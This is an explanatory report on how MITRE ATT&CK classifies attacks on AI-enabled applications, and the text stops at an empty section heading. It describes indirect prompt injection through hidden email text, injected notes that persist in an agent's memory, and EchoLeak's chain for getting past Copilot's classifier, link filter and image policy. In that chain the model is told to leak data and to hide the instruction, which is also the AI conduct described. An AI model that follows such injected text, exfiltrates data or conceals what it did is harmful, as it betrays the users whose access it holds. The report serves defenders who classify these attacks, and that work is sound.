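# MITRE ATT&amp;CK and attacks on AI-enabled applications: what it describes and what it leaves out

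## What is ATT&amp;CK, and what makes an AI-enabled application different?

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of what intruders do in computer networks. MITRE, an American not-for-profit research organisation, maintains it, revises it about twice a year and makes it free for anyone to use. Security teams use it as a shared vocabulary. For example, "T1566.001" in an incident report means that the intruder emailed someone a malicious attachment. When MITRE (2026) announced an advisory council for the catalogue in February, it cited a 2022 survey in which more than 80% of North American organisations rated ATT&CK "critical" or "very important" to their security operations strategy. MITRE owns the catalogue and does not name the analyst it quotes for this figure, so the figure is better evidence of wide use than of an exact share.

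MITRE wrote ATT&CK to describe attacks on networks of laptops, servers and user accounts. Companies have since added software to those networks that uses a language model to interpret incoming text and select the next action. How well ATT&CK describes attacks on this software depends on how both the framework and the software work.

### Where the catalogue came from

*MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the project's design paper, traces the catalogue to FMX, a research programme that began in 2010 and gave researchers access to a live part of MITRE's corporate network. One team played the intruder, copying the behaviour of known hacking groups, while another searched the machines' records for signs of the intrusion. Both teams needed the same list of known intruder behaviour, and the first version of ATT&CK, from September 2013, was that list, mainly for Windows. MITRE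 published it in May 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics, and later extended it to macOS, Linux, mobile devices, cloud services and industrial control systems.

The FMX exercises started from the assumption that the intruder was already inside, and measured how well defenders could detect documented behaviour. This approach still shapes the catalogue, which divides attacks by the intruder's actions rather than by the flaws that made them possible. It describes each action in enough detail for a defender to connect it to a record or a countermeasure. Strom and colleagues say that ATT&CK is not an exhaustive list of ways to attack software, and they refer readers who want one to two other MITRE catalogues, CAPEC and CWE.

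### Tactics, techniques and procedures

MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a tactic as the "why" of an attack, meaning the adversary's immediate goal, such as obtaining credentials. A technique is the "how", a general way of reaching that goal, such as dumping credentials from the operating system. A sub-technique is a narrower variant, such as reading them from the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins. A procedure is what one adversary did, for instance using PowerShell, the Windows scripting tool, to inject code into LSASS and scrape its memory. That procedure combines three behaviours (PowerShell, process injection and credential dumping), so an analyst may need several entries to describe it.

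On the ATT&CK website, the tactics form the columns of a matrix and the techniques fill the cells below them. A technique that serves more than one goal appears in more than one column. Each technique has an ID, such as T1566, and its sub-techniques add a suffix, as in T1566.001.

Mobile devices and industrial control systems have their own matrices, but the Enterprise matrix, which covers ordinary office networks and cloud services, is the one that matters for most AI-enabled applications. Version 20, released on 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Version 18, released a year earlier, had 14 tactics, 216 techniques and 475 sub-techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). MITRE added the extra tactic in April 2026 by splitting Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, so older texts list 14 tactics and use the old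 name.

These are the 15 tactics in the order in which MITRE lists them:

| Tactic | What the adversary is after |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Information for planning a later operation |
| Resource Development | Infrastructure, accounts or tools to attack with |
| Initial Access | A way into the network |
| Execution | Getting malicious code to run |
| Persistence | Keeping the foothold |
| Privilege Escalation | Higher permissions |
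| Stealth | Hiding, or passing for normal activity |
| Defense Impairment | Breaking the tools that defenders see with and rely on |
| Credential Access | Account names and passwords |
| Discovery | Knowledge of how the environment is laid out |
| Lateral Movement | Reaching further systems from the first one |
| Collection | Gathering the data worth having |
| Command and Control | A line to the compromised systems, for steering them |
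| Exfiltration | Getting the data out |
| Impact | Manipulating, interrupting or destroying systems and data |

MITRE says the tactics have no fixed order and a single intrusion need not include all of them, although the list looks like a timeline, with planning at the top and damage at the bottom. An intruder who reaches a second machine may go back to Discovery, then to Credential Access, then to Discovery again. MITRE contrasts this with the Cyber Kill Chain, an older model from the defence company Lockheed Martin, which puts an attack into ordered phases.

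The attacker's goal determines which column an action belongs in. Strom and colleagues give the example of deleting files, which belongs under what was then Defense Evasion if the intruder is covering their tracks, and under Impact if they want to hurt the victim, although the command may be identical. Anyone who maps an attack therefore has to judge the intruder's purpose, which is already difficult when the intruder is human.

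### An ordinary intrusion, mapped

Suppose an employee receives an email about an overdue invoice, with a Word document attached. When she opens the document, it runs a PowerShell script that downloads a program. The program reads the passwords saved in her browser and sends them to the intruder's server over the same connection it uses to receive commands.

The mail is Phishing: Spearphishing Attachment (T1566.001), under Initial Access. MITRE's *Phishing* (2020) adds that such mails usually depend on the recipient opening the file, which is a separate technique, User Execution. The script is PowerShell (T1059.001), under Execution. PowerShell ships with Windows and administrators use it routinely, so MITRE's *Command and Scripting Interpreter* (2020) covers only its abuse. The password theft is T1555.003, under Credential Access. MITRE's *Credentials from Password Stores* lists many cases,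 including malware named BeaverTail that collected Firefox logins from the files where the browser stores them. The last step is T1041, under Exfiltration, which MITRE's *Exfiltration Over C2 Channel* (2017) limits to data sent over the existing command and control connection.

The DFIR Report's *CONTInuing the Bazar Ransomware Story* (2021) describes a real intrusion from August 2021, in which unidentified attackers spent five days in a victim's network before encrypting it. The intrusion began with a BazarLoader malware infection. The attackers then dumped LSASS memory with Process Hacker, uploaded company data to the storage service Mega, and finally ran a script that encrypted most of the machines in the domain. The outline resembles the invoice story, but the mapping differs. The attackers took the credentials from LSASS instead of a browser, which is a different technique. The upload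 to Mega is not T1041, because the data went to a public storage service. The encryption adds a step under Impact.

An ATT&CK mapping is only as certain as the incident report it is based on. In the case MITRE files as *C0015* (2022), nobody saw the first step. The investigators thought a phishing email was the likely source, and MITRE kept the word "likely" in its procedure example.

An ATT&CK mapping is also only as complete as the reporting behind it. MITRE's *Juicy Mix* (2024) covers a 2022 campaign in which the group OilRig attacked Israeli organisations. The mapping includes script droppers, theft of browser passwords and the staging of stolen files in a temporary folder, but no phishing or exfiltration techniques. The malware presumably reached its victims somehow, and attackers who stage files usually intend to exfiltrate them. The missing techniques most likely reflect the limits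 of the public reporting and don't prove that those steps never happened.

### What MITRE accepts as evidence

MITRE's *Contribute* limits new ATT&CK entries to behaviour that adversaries have used in real operations. It excludes hypothetical techniques, laboratory demonstrations, and methods known only from red-team exercises, in which hired testers play the attacker. Contributors must supply references showing adversary use and explain how the behaviour differs from what the catalogue already describes.

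MITRE's documents differ somewhat on whether research can support adding a technique without reported use. In the 2020 revision of the design paper, Strom and colleagues graded evidence from publicly reported use down to no reported use. At the low end, they allowed published attack research at MITRE's discretion, because intruders tend to pick up published methods. The *Frequently Asked Questions* still mention research on new techniques as a source, provided it is close to what adversaries commonly do. The instructions to contributors make no exception for research.

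The difference matters for AI-enabled applications because much of the public knowledge about attacks on them comes from researchers who tried an attack on a product and published the result. Under the strict rule, ATT&CK leaves out such an attack, however reliably it works, until somebody catches an adversary using it. Strom and colleagues also concede that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public. An attack may therefore be missing from ATT&CK because adversaries do not use it, or because they do and nobody has publicly reported it.

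MITRE may also have filed the attack under an existing name. According to the design paper, the maintainers ask whether an adversary carries out a new behaviour differently from known techniques, and whether defenders would need different records to detect it or different measures to stop it. If the answers are no, they add the behaviour as another example under an existing technique. This test is reasonable, and it is also the right one for deciding whether an attack on an agent needs a new name or is an old attack carried out by an unfamiliar route.

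### How an agent works

An AI-enabled application is software in which a trained model interprets input or chooses actions. The simplest case is a plain chatbot, which takes in text and returns text. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that the model's output triggers actions. For example, a sales manager might tell an assistant with access to her mailbox and calendar, "Go through today's mail and put any meetings in my calendar."

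1. The software around the model assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive at this step. It contains the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, the earlier conversation and the manager's request.
2. The software passes the context to the model, and the model produces a continuation of it.
3. That continuation may be an answer for the user, or it may be a tool call: a short structured text that names a tool and its arguments, here "read the inbox" and today's date. The model itself opens no mailbox. The software parses the tool call, perhaps checks it against a list of permissions or asks the user to confirm, and then carries it out with the access that the manager has granted.
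4. The software adds the result, in this case the full text of the day's mails, to the context and runs the model again. The next output may be a calendar entry, then another, until the model produces a final answer with no tool call in it.

After the fourth step, the context contains the manager's request and text from anyone who wrote to her that day. The model processes all of it, instructions and data alike, as one sequence of tokens, the small units into which the software breaks text.

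Conventional software can keep instructions and data apart. When a well-written web shop looks up a customer's name in a database, it sends the command and the name separately, and the database never executes the name, even if the customer has typed a command into the name field. Language models have no separate slot for data. Developers label parts of the context, marking where the user's turn begins or a tool result ends, and train models to give some parts more weight than others. This training helps, but it does not guarantee separation as the database does, because the labels sit in the same sequence as everything else and the weighting is a learned tendency that an attacker can try to overcome with the right wording.

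### Prompt injection

Prompt injection exploits this by giving a model input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct if the attacker types the input into the application, as when a visitor tells a shop's chatbot to ignore its rules and reveal its standing instructions. It is indirect if the model reads the input in outside content, such as a web page, a shared document or an email.

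A stranger could send the sales manager an email with a request, in white text on a white background, to forward the latest contract to an outside address. The manager doesn't see the request, but the software puts it into the model's context with the rest of the email. If the model follows the request, its next output is a tool call that sends the contract. The software carries out the call because the assistant is allowed to send email.

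As in the invoice story, an email comes in and data goes out, but almost all the steps in between are missing. No script ran on the manager's computer and nobody stole a password. The machine that sent the contract was working as its makers intended, under a valid account. A defender watching for strange processes would see none. The best trace of the attack would be the text of the prompts and tool calls, if anyone had kept it.

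MITRE also runs ATLAS, a separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, and its IDs begin with "AML". According to MITRE (2026), recent additions to ATLAS include playbooks for rehearsing such attacks, starting with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots.

In MITRE ATLAS's definition of indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001), the malicious prompt arrives through a "separate data channel", such as a database or a website. This channel is separate from the user's keyboard, but it ends in the same context as the user's input, which is why the attack works. ATT&CK itself has had techniques for direct and indirect prompt injection only since version 20, so statements that it has no such category have been out of date since October 2026.

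Instructions can also be hidden in images. Willison (2025), a software developer who logs such findings, reported that the security team of the browser maker Brave had done this in a way that a person would not notice but an AI browser working from a screenshot would pick up. In November 2025 he also noted that Google listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as "known issues" in Antigravity, its coding tool. Google was working on fixes but would not pay researchers for reporting those problems again. These findings show that the attacks work on real products, but they are not, on their own, evidence that adversaries use them, so they do not meet MITRE's rule.

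Prompt injection is different from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two. A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce what its training or safeguards are meant to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. The request in the mail to the sales manager, to forward a contract, is acceptable in itself and is a problem only because of who made it.

### Three situations that sources mix up

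Writers use "AI attack" for at least three situations, and ATT&CK fits them very differently.

In an attack on the model, the adversary targets what a model has learned or how it responds. The adversary might add doctored examples to a malware filter's training data so that the filter learns to allow one family of malware, or might query a commercial model often enough to train a copy of it. Jailbreaks are also attacks on the model. The victim's network may show no intrusion.

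In an attack through an application's agent, the adversary uses the model and the agent's permissions to reach the contract, the mailbox or the server behind the agent. The white-letter mail is an example. It exploits how a model responds, so the line between this and an attack on the model is not sharp, but the harm comes from the tool call. If a chatbot with no tools received the same sentence, the worst result would be a bad answer.

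In an AI-assisted attack, the intruder uses the model, and the victim may not use any AI at all. Version 20 of ATT&CK includes one such case, a breach of Mexican government infrastructure. MITRE records that the adversary tasked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with running a disguised PowerShell payload on five domain controllers, the servers that manage logins for a Windows network. MITRE files this under T1059.001, the same entry as the script in the invoice story, because the payload was PowerShell regardless of who or what launched it. The novelty in such cases is on the attacker's side. Anthropic expects that attackers will come to differ mainly in their scaffolding, the code and tooling around a model that lets it chain the stages of an attack together without a person.

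One incident can combine these situations, for instance when an intruder uses an AI to write the hidden instructions for somebody else's agent. It is still useful to identify the model's role in each case. The Mexican breach is good evidence that ATT&CK can record what an AI-assisted intruder does to ordinary servers, but it doesn't show whether ATT&CK can record the attack on the sales manager's assistant, where the malicious actions appear in the logs as her own software using her own account.

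## What does ATT&CK itself now say about AI?

Before October 2026, ATT&CK had no technique for what happened to the sales manager's assistant. Its AI-specific techniques covered intruders who use AI, for instance to research a target or write a phishing email. Version 20 added techniques for attacks on the victim's own AI. In the release notes, MITRE mentions "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" without defining either term, so the last column of this table is an interpretation.

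| Entry | ID | Tactic | Added | Role of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence | T1588.007 | Resource Development | March 2024 | Attacker's tool |
| Query Public AI Services | T1682 | Reconnaissance | v19, April 2026 | Attacker's tool |
| Generate Content | T1683 | Resource Development | v19, April 2026 | Attacker's tool, though the attacker may use none |
| Indirect Prompt Injection | T1698 | Execution | v20, October 2026 | Target |
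| Direct Prompt Injection | T1699 | Execution | v20, October 2026 | Target |

### Intruders who use AI

The oldest entry is Artificial Intelligence, a sub-technique of Obtain Capabilities, which covers acquiring tools for an attack. MITRE created it on 11 March 2024, according to Y-Security's *T1588.007 Artificial Intelligence*, a copy of the ATT&CK page. MITRE defines it as gaining access to generative AI tools, such as language models, to help with other techniques. Adversaries may use these tools to do reconnaissance, write simple scripts, write phishing text in several languages or develop payloads.

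Some procedure examples fit this definition better than others. In the campaign Anthropic reported, the adversary obtained access to Claude Code, which is what the sub-technique describes. MITRE also lists LazyWiper, a program that destroys data, because nonsensical comments in its code suggest that a language model wrote it. This is weak evidence, since human programmers also leave nonsensical comments.

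MITRE records LAMEHUG, malware that the Russian group APT28 has used, under Resource Development, but of the examples it fits there least well. The malware can query a language model for commands to run on systems that the group has already compromised, so this use of AI is part of the intrusion itself. The detection note says that much of the activity takes place outside the target's visibility. That is true when an intruder opens a chatbot account at home, but if LAMEHUG contacts the model from the victim's machine, the victim could in principle see the traffic.

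MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) covers the next step, in which the adversary asks a public AI service about a target. It may ask about staff and their contact details, the technology an organisation uses, business relationships that would make a pretext plausible, or damaging facts that could be used for extortion. MITRE gives two examples, citing reports from Google and Microsoft. The Iranian group APT42 used language models to search for official email addresses and research potential business partners, and the North Korean group Kimsuky used them to identify think tanks and experts worth targeting. Google and Microsoft both have a stake in AI services, and the provider of such a service is much better placed than the target to notice the queries.

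MITRE assigns the technique to the platform "PRE", its label for behaviour before a compromise, and says that preventive controls cannot easily mitigate it. *Detection of Query Public AI Services* (MITRE, 2026) advises defenders to concentrate on related stages such as Initial Access. Analysts can therefore use the entry to describe an adversary, but it offers almost no help in detecting the technique.

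Generate Content covers material that an adversary makes by hand, commissions or produces with AI, so a forged letter gets the same ID whether a person or a model wrote it. The *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre that MITRE runs, lists two sub-techniques, one for written material such as phishing lures and fake job postings, and one for audio, images and video. Malicious code belongs under Develop Capabilities instead.

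Suppose the intruder behind the overdue invoice had subscribed to a chatbot, asked it who handles payments at the company, and had it write the email. An analyst who somehow knew all this would add three entries for the preparation: T1588.007 for the subscription, T1682 for the question and T1683 for the email text. The attachment would still be recorded as T1566.001, and the entries after it would not change either.

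That is because MITRE classifies behaviour and not tools, according to *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), a news item from the security vendor Positive Technologies. The item adds that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper but doesn't change the underlying actions. MITRE often mentions AI inside a general entry instead of adding a new one. Social Engineering (T1684), for example, includes AI-enabled voice calls to a help desk as well as ordinary ones.

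### Prompt injection before version 20

Version 19 mentioned prompt injection only as an example in a new entry on a different behaviour. The entry describes characters that take up space in a file but display nothing, which adversaries can use to conceal malicious content. According to the definition, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense quotes, some adversaries embed AI prompt injections in emails or documents this way. The entry covers only the hiding of the instruction, so it doesn't apply if the attacker leaves the instruction visible on a web page that no person is likely to read.

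Analysts who wanted to record the injection itself had to use techniques written for other attacks. In an April advisory, Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) told security teams to map indirect prompt injection to four existing techniques: Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059), Phishing (T1566), Obfuscated Files or Information (T1027) and Data from Cloud Storage (T1530). Each matches part of some attacks. The email to the sales manager arrived like a phishing email and hid its text like an obfuscated file, but no command interpreter ran, and the contract was not necessarily in cloud storage. None of the four describes a model following a stranger's instructions, and a defender who searched old incident records for any of them would mostly find ordinary intrusions.

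Gurple's *Prompt Injection*, a page from a personal project that compares security frameworks, was more cautious, pointing to the Execution tactic as a whole rather than a specific technique. It also listed several entries from CWE, MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, including those for command injection and code injection. So at least one outside analyst had reached this classification before MITRE adopted it in October.

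### The two new techniques

*Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, Rees's study aid for security exams, lists Direct and Indirect Prompt Injection under Execution, but not under Initial Access or Persistence. Rees counts nine additions to the Enterprise matrix in v20, only some of which concern AI. This count agrees with MITRE's totals, which rose from 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques in v19 to 227 and 479 in v20.

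ATT&CK lists direct and indirect prompt injection as separate techniques, whereas ATLAS makes indirect injection a sub-technique of a general prompt injection entry. An investigator using ATT&CK who finds that a model followed hostile instructions, but cannot tell whether they came from a user or a document, therefore has no parent technique to record and must guess or record both. Phishing does have a parent technique, T1566, which an investigator can record without knowing whether the email carried a link or an attachment.

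MITRE tells contributors that it accepts only behaviour that adversaries have used in real operations, so the new entries suggest that it has seen credible reports of prompt injection by real attackers. This is a reasonable inference but not proof, because the design paper also allows for published research.

### Can a model "execute" text?

MITRE defines Execution as the tactic in which the adversary "is trying to run malicious code." The email to the sales manager contained no code, only a request in English. MITRE can file it under Execution only by treating the model as an interpreter, like PowerShell, and the request as its script.

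This comparison works well for an agent. PowerShell is a legitimate program that follows the script it is given, and it does harm when an attacker supplies the script. An agent is also a legitimate program, and its next action depends on the text in its context. In Microsoft's (2025) similar description of indirect prompt injection, the attacker supplies data that the model "misinterprets as instructions", which may lead to stolen data or unintended actions with the user's credentials.

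The Execution column already contained attacks that work through an intermediary. In User Execution (T1204), a person opens the attacker's file. In Poisoned Pipeline Execution (T1677), the attacker plants malicious code where an automated software build system will run it with the build system's permissions. Indirect prompt injection is very similar to this, with an AI assistant in place of the build system and an English sentence in place of the planted code.

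The comparison is weaker on reliability, because PowerShell runs the same script the same way every time, whereas a model may ignore a hidden request, or follow it on one run and not the next. Finding the request in a mailbox is therefore not evidence that anything executed. With phishing, an analyst can record T1566 as soon as the email arrives, even if nobody opens it. A technique under Execution should require some sign that the model acted on the text, such as a tool call. Unless analysts agree on this, some will record attempts under T1698 while others record only successes, and their counts will not be comparable.

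Not every prompt injection leads to an action. If a visitor persuades a shop's chatbot to reveal its system prompt, and the chatbot has no tools, the visitor receives only text and nothing has run in the usual sense. ATT&CK assigns tactics by the adversary's goal, and this visitor wanted information, so Discovery or Collection would fit better than Execution. Yet v20 still classifies the attack as Direct Prompt Injection, which it places under Execution.

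MITRE classifies talking a model into following instructions as Execution, but doing the same to a person as Stealth. Rees's matrix lists Social Engineering under Stealth, even though the technique's definition includes influencing users into the "execution of adversary-supplied instructions". An attacker who deceives someone usually has several aims, and MITRE has to decide which to emphasise.

Even so, Execution is the best single choice for attacks on agents, because an attacker's email becomes a successful attack when the model starts to follow its instructions. It is a poor choice for chatbots that can only produce text.

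### What the other columns would have added

MITRE can list one technique under several tactics. For example, Rees lists Valid Accounts (T1078), the use of stolen or otherwise abused logins, under four tactics, because a working login can get an intruder in, keep them in, raise their permissions and make them look normal.

Prompt injection could reasonably be listed under Initial Access as well. Heaton (2026), in *Prompt injection is not the new SQL injection*, summarises a rival scheme by the security researcher Bruce Schneier and others, who call these attacks "promptware" and divide them into seven stages. Prompt injection is the first stage, initial access. The attacker then gets past the model's safety guardrails, explores the connected tools, persists in long-term memory or a database, fetches further instructions from the internet, spreads to other users or systems, and finally steals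 data, commits fraud or runs code. MITRE's ATLAS entry, as copied in insidejob's *LLM Prompt Injection*, also describes prompt injection as a possible "initial access vector", although ATLAS files it under Execution.

The email was also the attacker's only contact with the sales manager's company. If an analyst records only T1698, for the email's effect, the mapping has no Initial Access step and suggests that the attacker was already inside. A security team that reviews its defences column by column will find no technique named for AI under Initial Access.

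However, MITRE's choice follows an existing pattern. ATT&CK separates the delivery of an attack from the moment it takes effect, as with Phishing and User Execution in the invoice story. Likewise, the arrival of the email is one technique and the model acting on its hidden text is another. This separation is useful because the same hidden text can arrive by many routes. Heaton mentions researchers who used the title of a Google Calendar invitation to start a covert video stream of the victim. An analyst can record that attack under the same technique as the email attack, with a different delivery technique.

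The delivery techniques are written for a different kind of victim. Phishing normally works by deceiving a person, but the sales manager never saw the request and so was not deceived. An analyst who uses T1566 for the email has to stretch its definition. A second listing under Initial Access would have avoided this but blurred the line between delivery and effect. The present arrangement is more precise, but only if analysts remember to record the delivery separately.

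The case for a listing under Persistence is weaker. In its copy of the ATLAS entry, MITRE says the effects of a prompt injection can last throughout an interactive session. They can last longer if the assistant has a long-term memory. The hostile text may get the model to save a note, which the software then loads into the context of later sessions. In that case it is the note that persists, so it makes sense to treat saving it as a separate step, as Schneier and his co-authors do.

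ATT&CK also needs an entry for the note left in the model's memory. Rees lists 22 techniques under Persistence, including scheduled tasks, modified login processes and software extensions, and none of their names refers to a model's memory. An analyst can record the first injection under T1698 and record it again when the note takes effect a week later. But to record the link between the two events, the analyst has to adapt a technique that MITRE wrote for something else.

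### Data that leaves through an agent

Version 20 reportedly also covers the end of the sales manager's story, when the contract leaves the company. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), a Japanese news report on the release, lists the removal of information through AI agents among the additions. It also lists the theft of app-specific passwords, which attackers use to get around multi-factor authentication.

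ATLAS already has a technique of this kind. According to Zenity, a security company that worked with MITRE on the agent techniques in ATLAS, the attacker's prompt makes the agent call a tool that can write or send something, with the stolen data in the tool's input. The agent might send an email, edit a document, update a customer record or generate an image, and each action looks legitimate.

This differs from Exfiltration Over C2 Channel (T1041), the technique in the invoice story, because the sales manager's assistant had no connection to an attacker's server. It sent one email through the company's own mail system. If the new ATT&CK entry has roughly the same scope as the one in ATLAS, ATT&CK now has specific names for both the point when the assistant began to follow the attacker's instructions and the point when the contract left the company. It had no specific name for either six months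 earlier.

### The end of Defense Evasion

In v19, on 28 April 2026, MITRE also split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. The change has little to do with AI, but it affects anyone comparing new mappings with old ones. Defense Evasion had covered both hiding from a defender's tools and breaking them. SCYTHE, a security company, places obfuscated files and process injection under Stealth, because the defender's tools keep running normally while the attacker stays hidden. Switching off an antivirus program now falls under Defense Impairment.

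Before the split, MITRE listed 47 techniques under Defense Evasion. Rees's v20 matrix has 31 under Stealth and 18 under Defense Impairment, with no technique in both. Over the same period, the Execution column grew from 17 techniques to 22, and prompt injection accounts for only two of the five additions.

Updating an old mapping therefore takes more than changing a name. Stealth kept Defense Evasion's ID, TA0005, while Defense Impairment received a new one, TA0112. If a database stores only tactic IDs, an old record of someone disabling antivirus software will now wrongly appear as Stealth. Some technique IDs changed as well. According to Hermes Codex, an unsigned security blog, MITRE merged Impair Defenses (T1562) into Disable or Modify Tools (T1685). Rees's matrix supports this, since it lists T1685 but not T1562 under Defense Impairment.

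The old scheme will remain in use for some time because much of the published work on AI and ATT&CK uses it. For example, Anthropic mapped the activity of 832 banned accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 and found AI use across "all 14 tactics". Researchers can compare those results with newer ones by starting from the techniques and looking up the current tactic for each.

Older records of prompt injection have a further gap that no conversion table can fill, because an attack from 2025 may appear under Phishing, Command and Scripting Interpreter or no technique at all, depending on who mapped it. Counts of T1698 and T1699 will start near zero in October 2026 and then rise, and much of the early rise will reflect analysts adopting the new IDs.

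## How is an attack through an agent mapped, step by step?

In training slides from 2024, MITRE divides mapping into five steps. The email that made the sales manager's assistant forward a contract can illustrate them.

1. Find the behaviour. According to the slides, this requires a shift in thinking away from indicators, which are traces such as a server address or the fingerprint of a malicious file. The outside address in the mail log is an indicator. The behaviour is that the assistant sent a contract to it.
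2. Research the behaviour. With an agent, this means finding out what text the software put into the context, which tools the model could call, and whose permissions the software used.
3. Translate the behaviour into a tactic by asking what the adversary wanted from it. Here the adversary wanted the contract outside the company, which is Exfiltration.
4. Identify the technique, and the sub-technique if the evidence goes that far.
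5. Compare the result with other analysts' work.

The analyst also writes down the procedure and the evidence for it. Otherwise readers cannot tell an observed step from an inferred one.

The *Decider Fact Sheet* (2023) from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes mappings as "important to get right and easy to get wrong". CISA built Decider, a tool in which the analyst answers a series of questions about the adversary's activity until only a suitable entry remains.

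An analyst who searches the catalogue by keyword instead of asking these questions may pick the wrong technique. Content Injection (T1659) and Input Injection (T1674) both sound like prompt injection, but the first covers inserting malicious material into a victim's network traffic, and the second covers simulating keystrokes. Choosing the tactic first would rule out only Content Injection, because Rees lists Input Injection under Execution, along with the prompt injection techniques, so the analyst also has to read the definitions.

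Agents make the third step harder. The adversary or the adversary's program performs each action in an ordinary intrusion, but in an attack through an agent, the adversary might only write some text, and the victim's own software does the rest. The analyst then has to map the software's actions by the adversary's goals.

### EchoLeak: an email that made Copilot leak data

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their own mail and files. Researchers at Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw on its servers in May and disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's account.

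In the paper, the attacker is an outsider who cannot query Copilot and can only email the company. Microsoft had three defences in place: a classifier that screened incoming text for prompt injection, a filter that removed external links from Copilot's answers, and a browser policy that blocked images from unapproved domains.

To get past the classifier, the attacker worded the email as an ordinary business request to its human reader. The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question about internal matters. Copilot's software then searched her mail and files for relevant text and added what it found, including the attacker's email, to the model's context. The model followed the email's instructions to pick out the most sensitive details in the context and write them into a web address on the attacker's server.

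Copilot's filter removed links in the usual format but missed links whose address is written separately from the link text. The employee would still have had to click on a link, so the attacker had Copilot produce an image, which the chat window loads automatically. The browser policy would have blocked an image from an unknown server, so the attacker routed the request through a Microsoft Teams preview service. That service was on the approved list and would fetch any address it received. The stolen data reached the attacker's server as part of the requested address.

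The email also told Copilot not to mention it. The employee would have seen, at most, what looked like a broken image.

Reddy and Gujral match these steps to lists of application risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit, and to security controls from NIST, the US standards institute. They do not use ATT&CK, so the ATT&CK mapping below is an interpretation.

| Step | What happened | v20 technique | Fit | What the label omits |
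|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker prepared a server to receive the data | Acquire Infrastructure (T1583), Resource Development | Good | Nothing important |
| 2 | The attacker emailed an employee | Phishing (T1566), Initial Access | Partial | The attack did not depend on deceiving her |
| 3 | The wording got past the classifier | Masquerading (T1036), Stealth | Weak | The disguise was for a model that screens text |
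| 4 | Copilot's software added the email to the context | None | None | How an outsider's text reached the model |
| 5 | The model followed the email | Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698), Execution | Good | The employee's question set it off |
| 6 | The model picked out sensitive details | Data from Information Repositories (T1213), Collection | Partial | Copilot did the searching, with her permissions |
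| 7 | The browser sent the data out through Teams | Exfiltration Over Web Service (T1567), Exfiltration | Partial | The model had written the data into an image address |
| 8 | The answer did not mention the email | Hide Artifacts (T1564), Stealth | Weak | The email itself stayed in plain view |

The mapping fits best at steps 1 and 5. The attacker's server is ordinary infrastructure, and T1698 describes exactly what went wrong inside Copilot. There is also good evidence for step 5, because the answer contained an address that only instructions in the attacker's email could have put there.

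The employee clicked on nothing, but she did have to use Copilot, so the usual description of EchoLeak as "zero-click" could mislead an analyst at this point. User Execution (T1204) is still the wrong technique, because it covers people who open or run what the attacker sent, and she may never have opened the email.

### Where two analysts could differ on EchoLeak

Analysts are most likely to disagree about step 2. The email arrived like a phishing email, but it carried no malicious attachment and did not need the employee to click on a link, so none of the phishing sub-techniques fits and the analyst has to use the parent technique, T1566. A colleague might prefer Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190), since EchoLeak was a software flaw with a CVE number and anyone on the internet could reach it by email. MITRE takes a similar view in ATLAS, where *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing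 Application* includes email, shared document systems and service desks among the applications through which an attacker can plant a prompt.

The security company Tech Jacks Solutions has published both answers. Its April 2026 mapping of indirect prompt injection includes T1566 but not T1190. In an undated article on prompt injection more generally, it instead chose T1190, together with Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059). For EchoLeak, T1566 is more useful because it points investigators to the mailbox, where the attacker's text still is.

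The right technique for step 6 depends on where Copilot got the data. T1213 is right if the data came from a shared document library, but Email Collection (T1114) is better if it came from other emails. Reddy and Gujral give the attacker's goal as internal "files or messages", which allows either. In a real case, only a record of what Copilot retrieved would show which one applies.

Analysts could also disagree about whether the attack involved privilege escalation. Reddy and Gujral call it a novel form of privilege escalation because an outsider got Copilot to reveal data they had no right to see. In ATT&CK, however, Privilege Escalation means gaining higher permissions, and nobody's permissions changed. Copilot could read the same files before and after the attack. The outsider benefited from the employee's access without holding it, so it is more accurate to leave this tactic out and describe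 the borrowed access in the procedure.

At step 7, one analyst might treat Teams as the web service that carried the data out (T1567), as in the table. Another might record Proxy (T1090), under Command and Control, because Teams only relayed the request. T1567 is preferable because the attacker was stealing data and had no compromised machine to steer. Exfiltration Over C2 Channel (T1041) is wrong for the same reason. Version 20 may offer a better option, as 三村 reported that MITRE has added an entry for the removal of information through AI agents. It would fit only if it covers data that a model writes into its answer, because Copilot did not call a tool to send anything.

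The analysts might also count the steps differently. The table has one row for the data leaving, but the attacker had to defeat both the link filter and the image policy to get it out. An analyst could give each bypass its own row under Exploitation for Stealth (T1211), which covers exploiting flaws to avoid detection or controls. The extra rows would show defenders more clearly which safeguards failed, but they would also make the attack look longer and more elaborate than one recorded less thoroughly.

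Such disagreements are normal even in more rigid schemes. Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale for software flaws, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both agreed that an attacker needed no privileges and no user interaction. That scale gives raters a fixed set of questions with a few permitted answers each, whereas ATT&CK leaves much more to judgement.

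### The steps of EchoLeak that have no label

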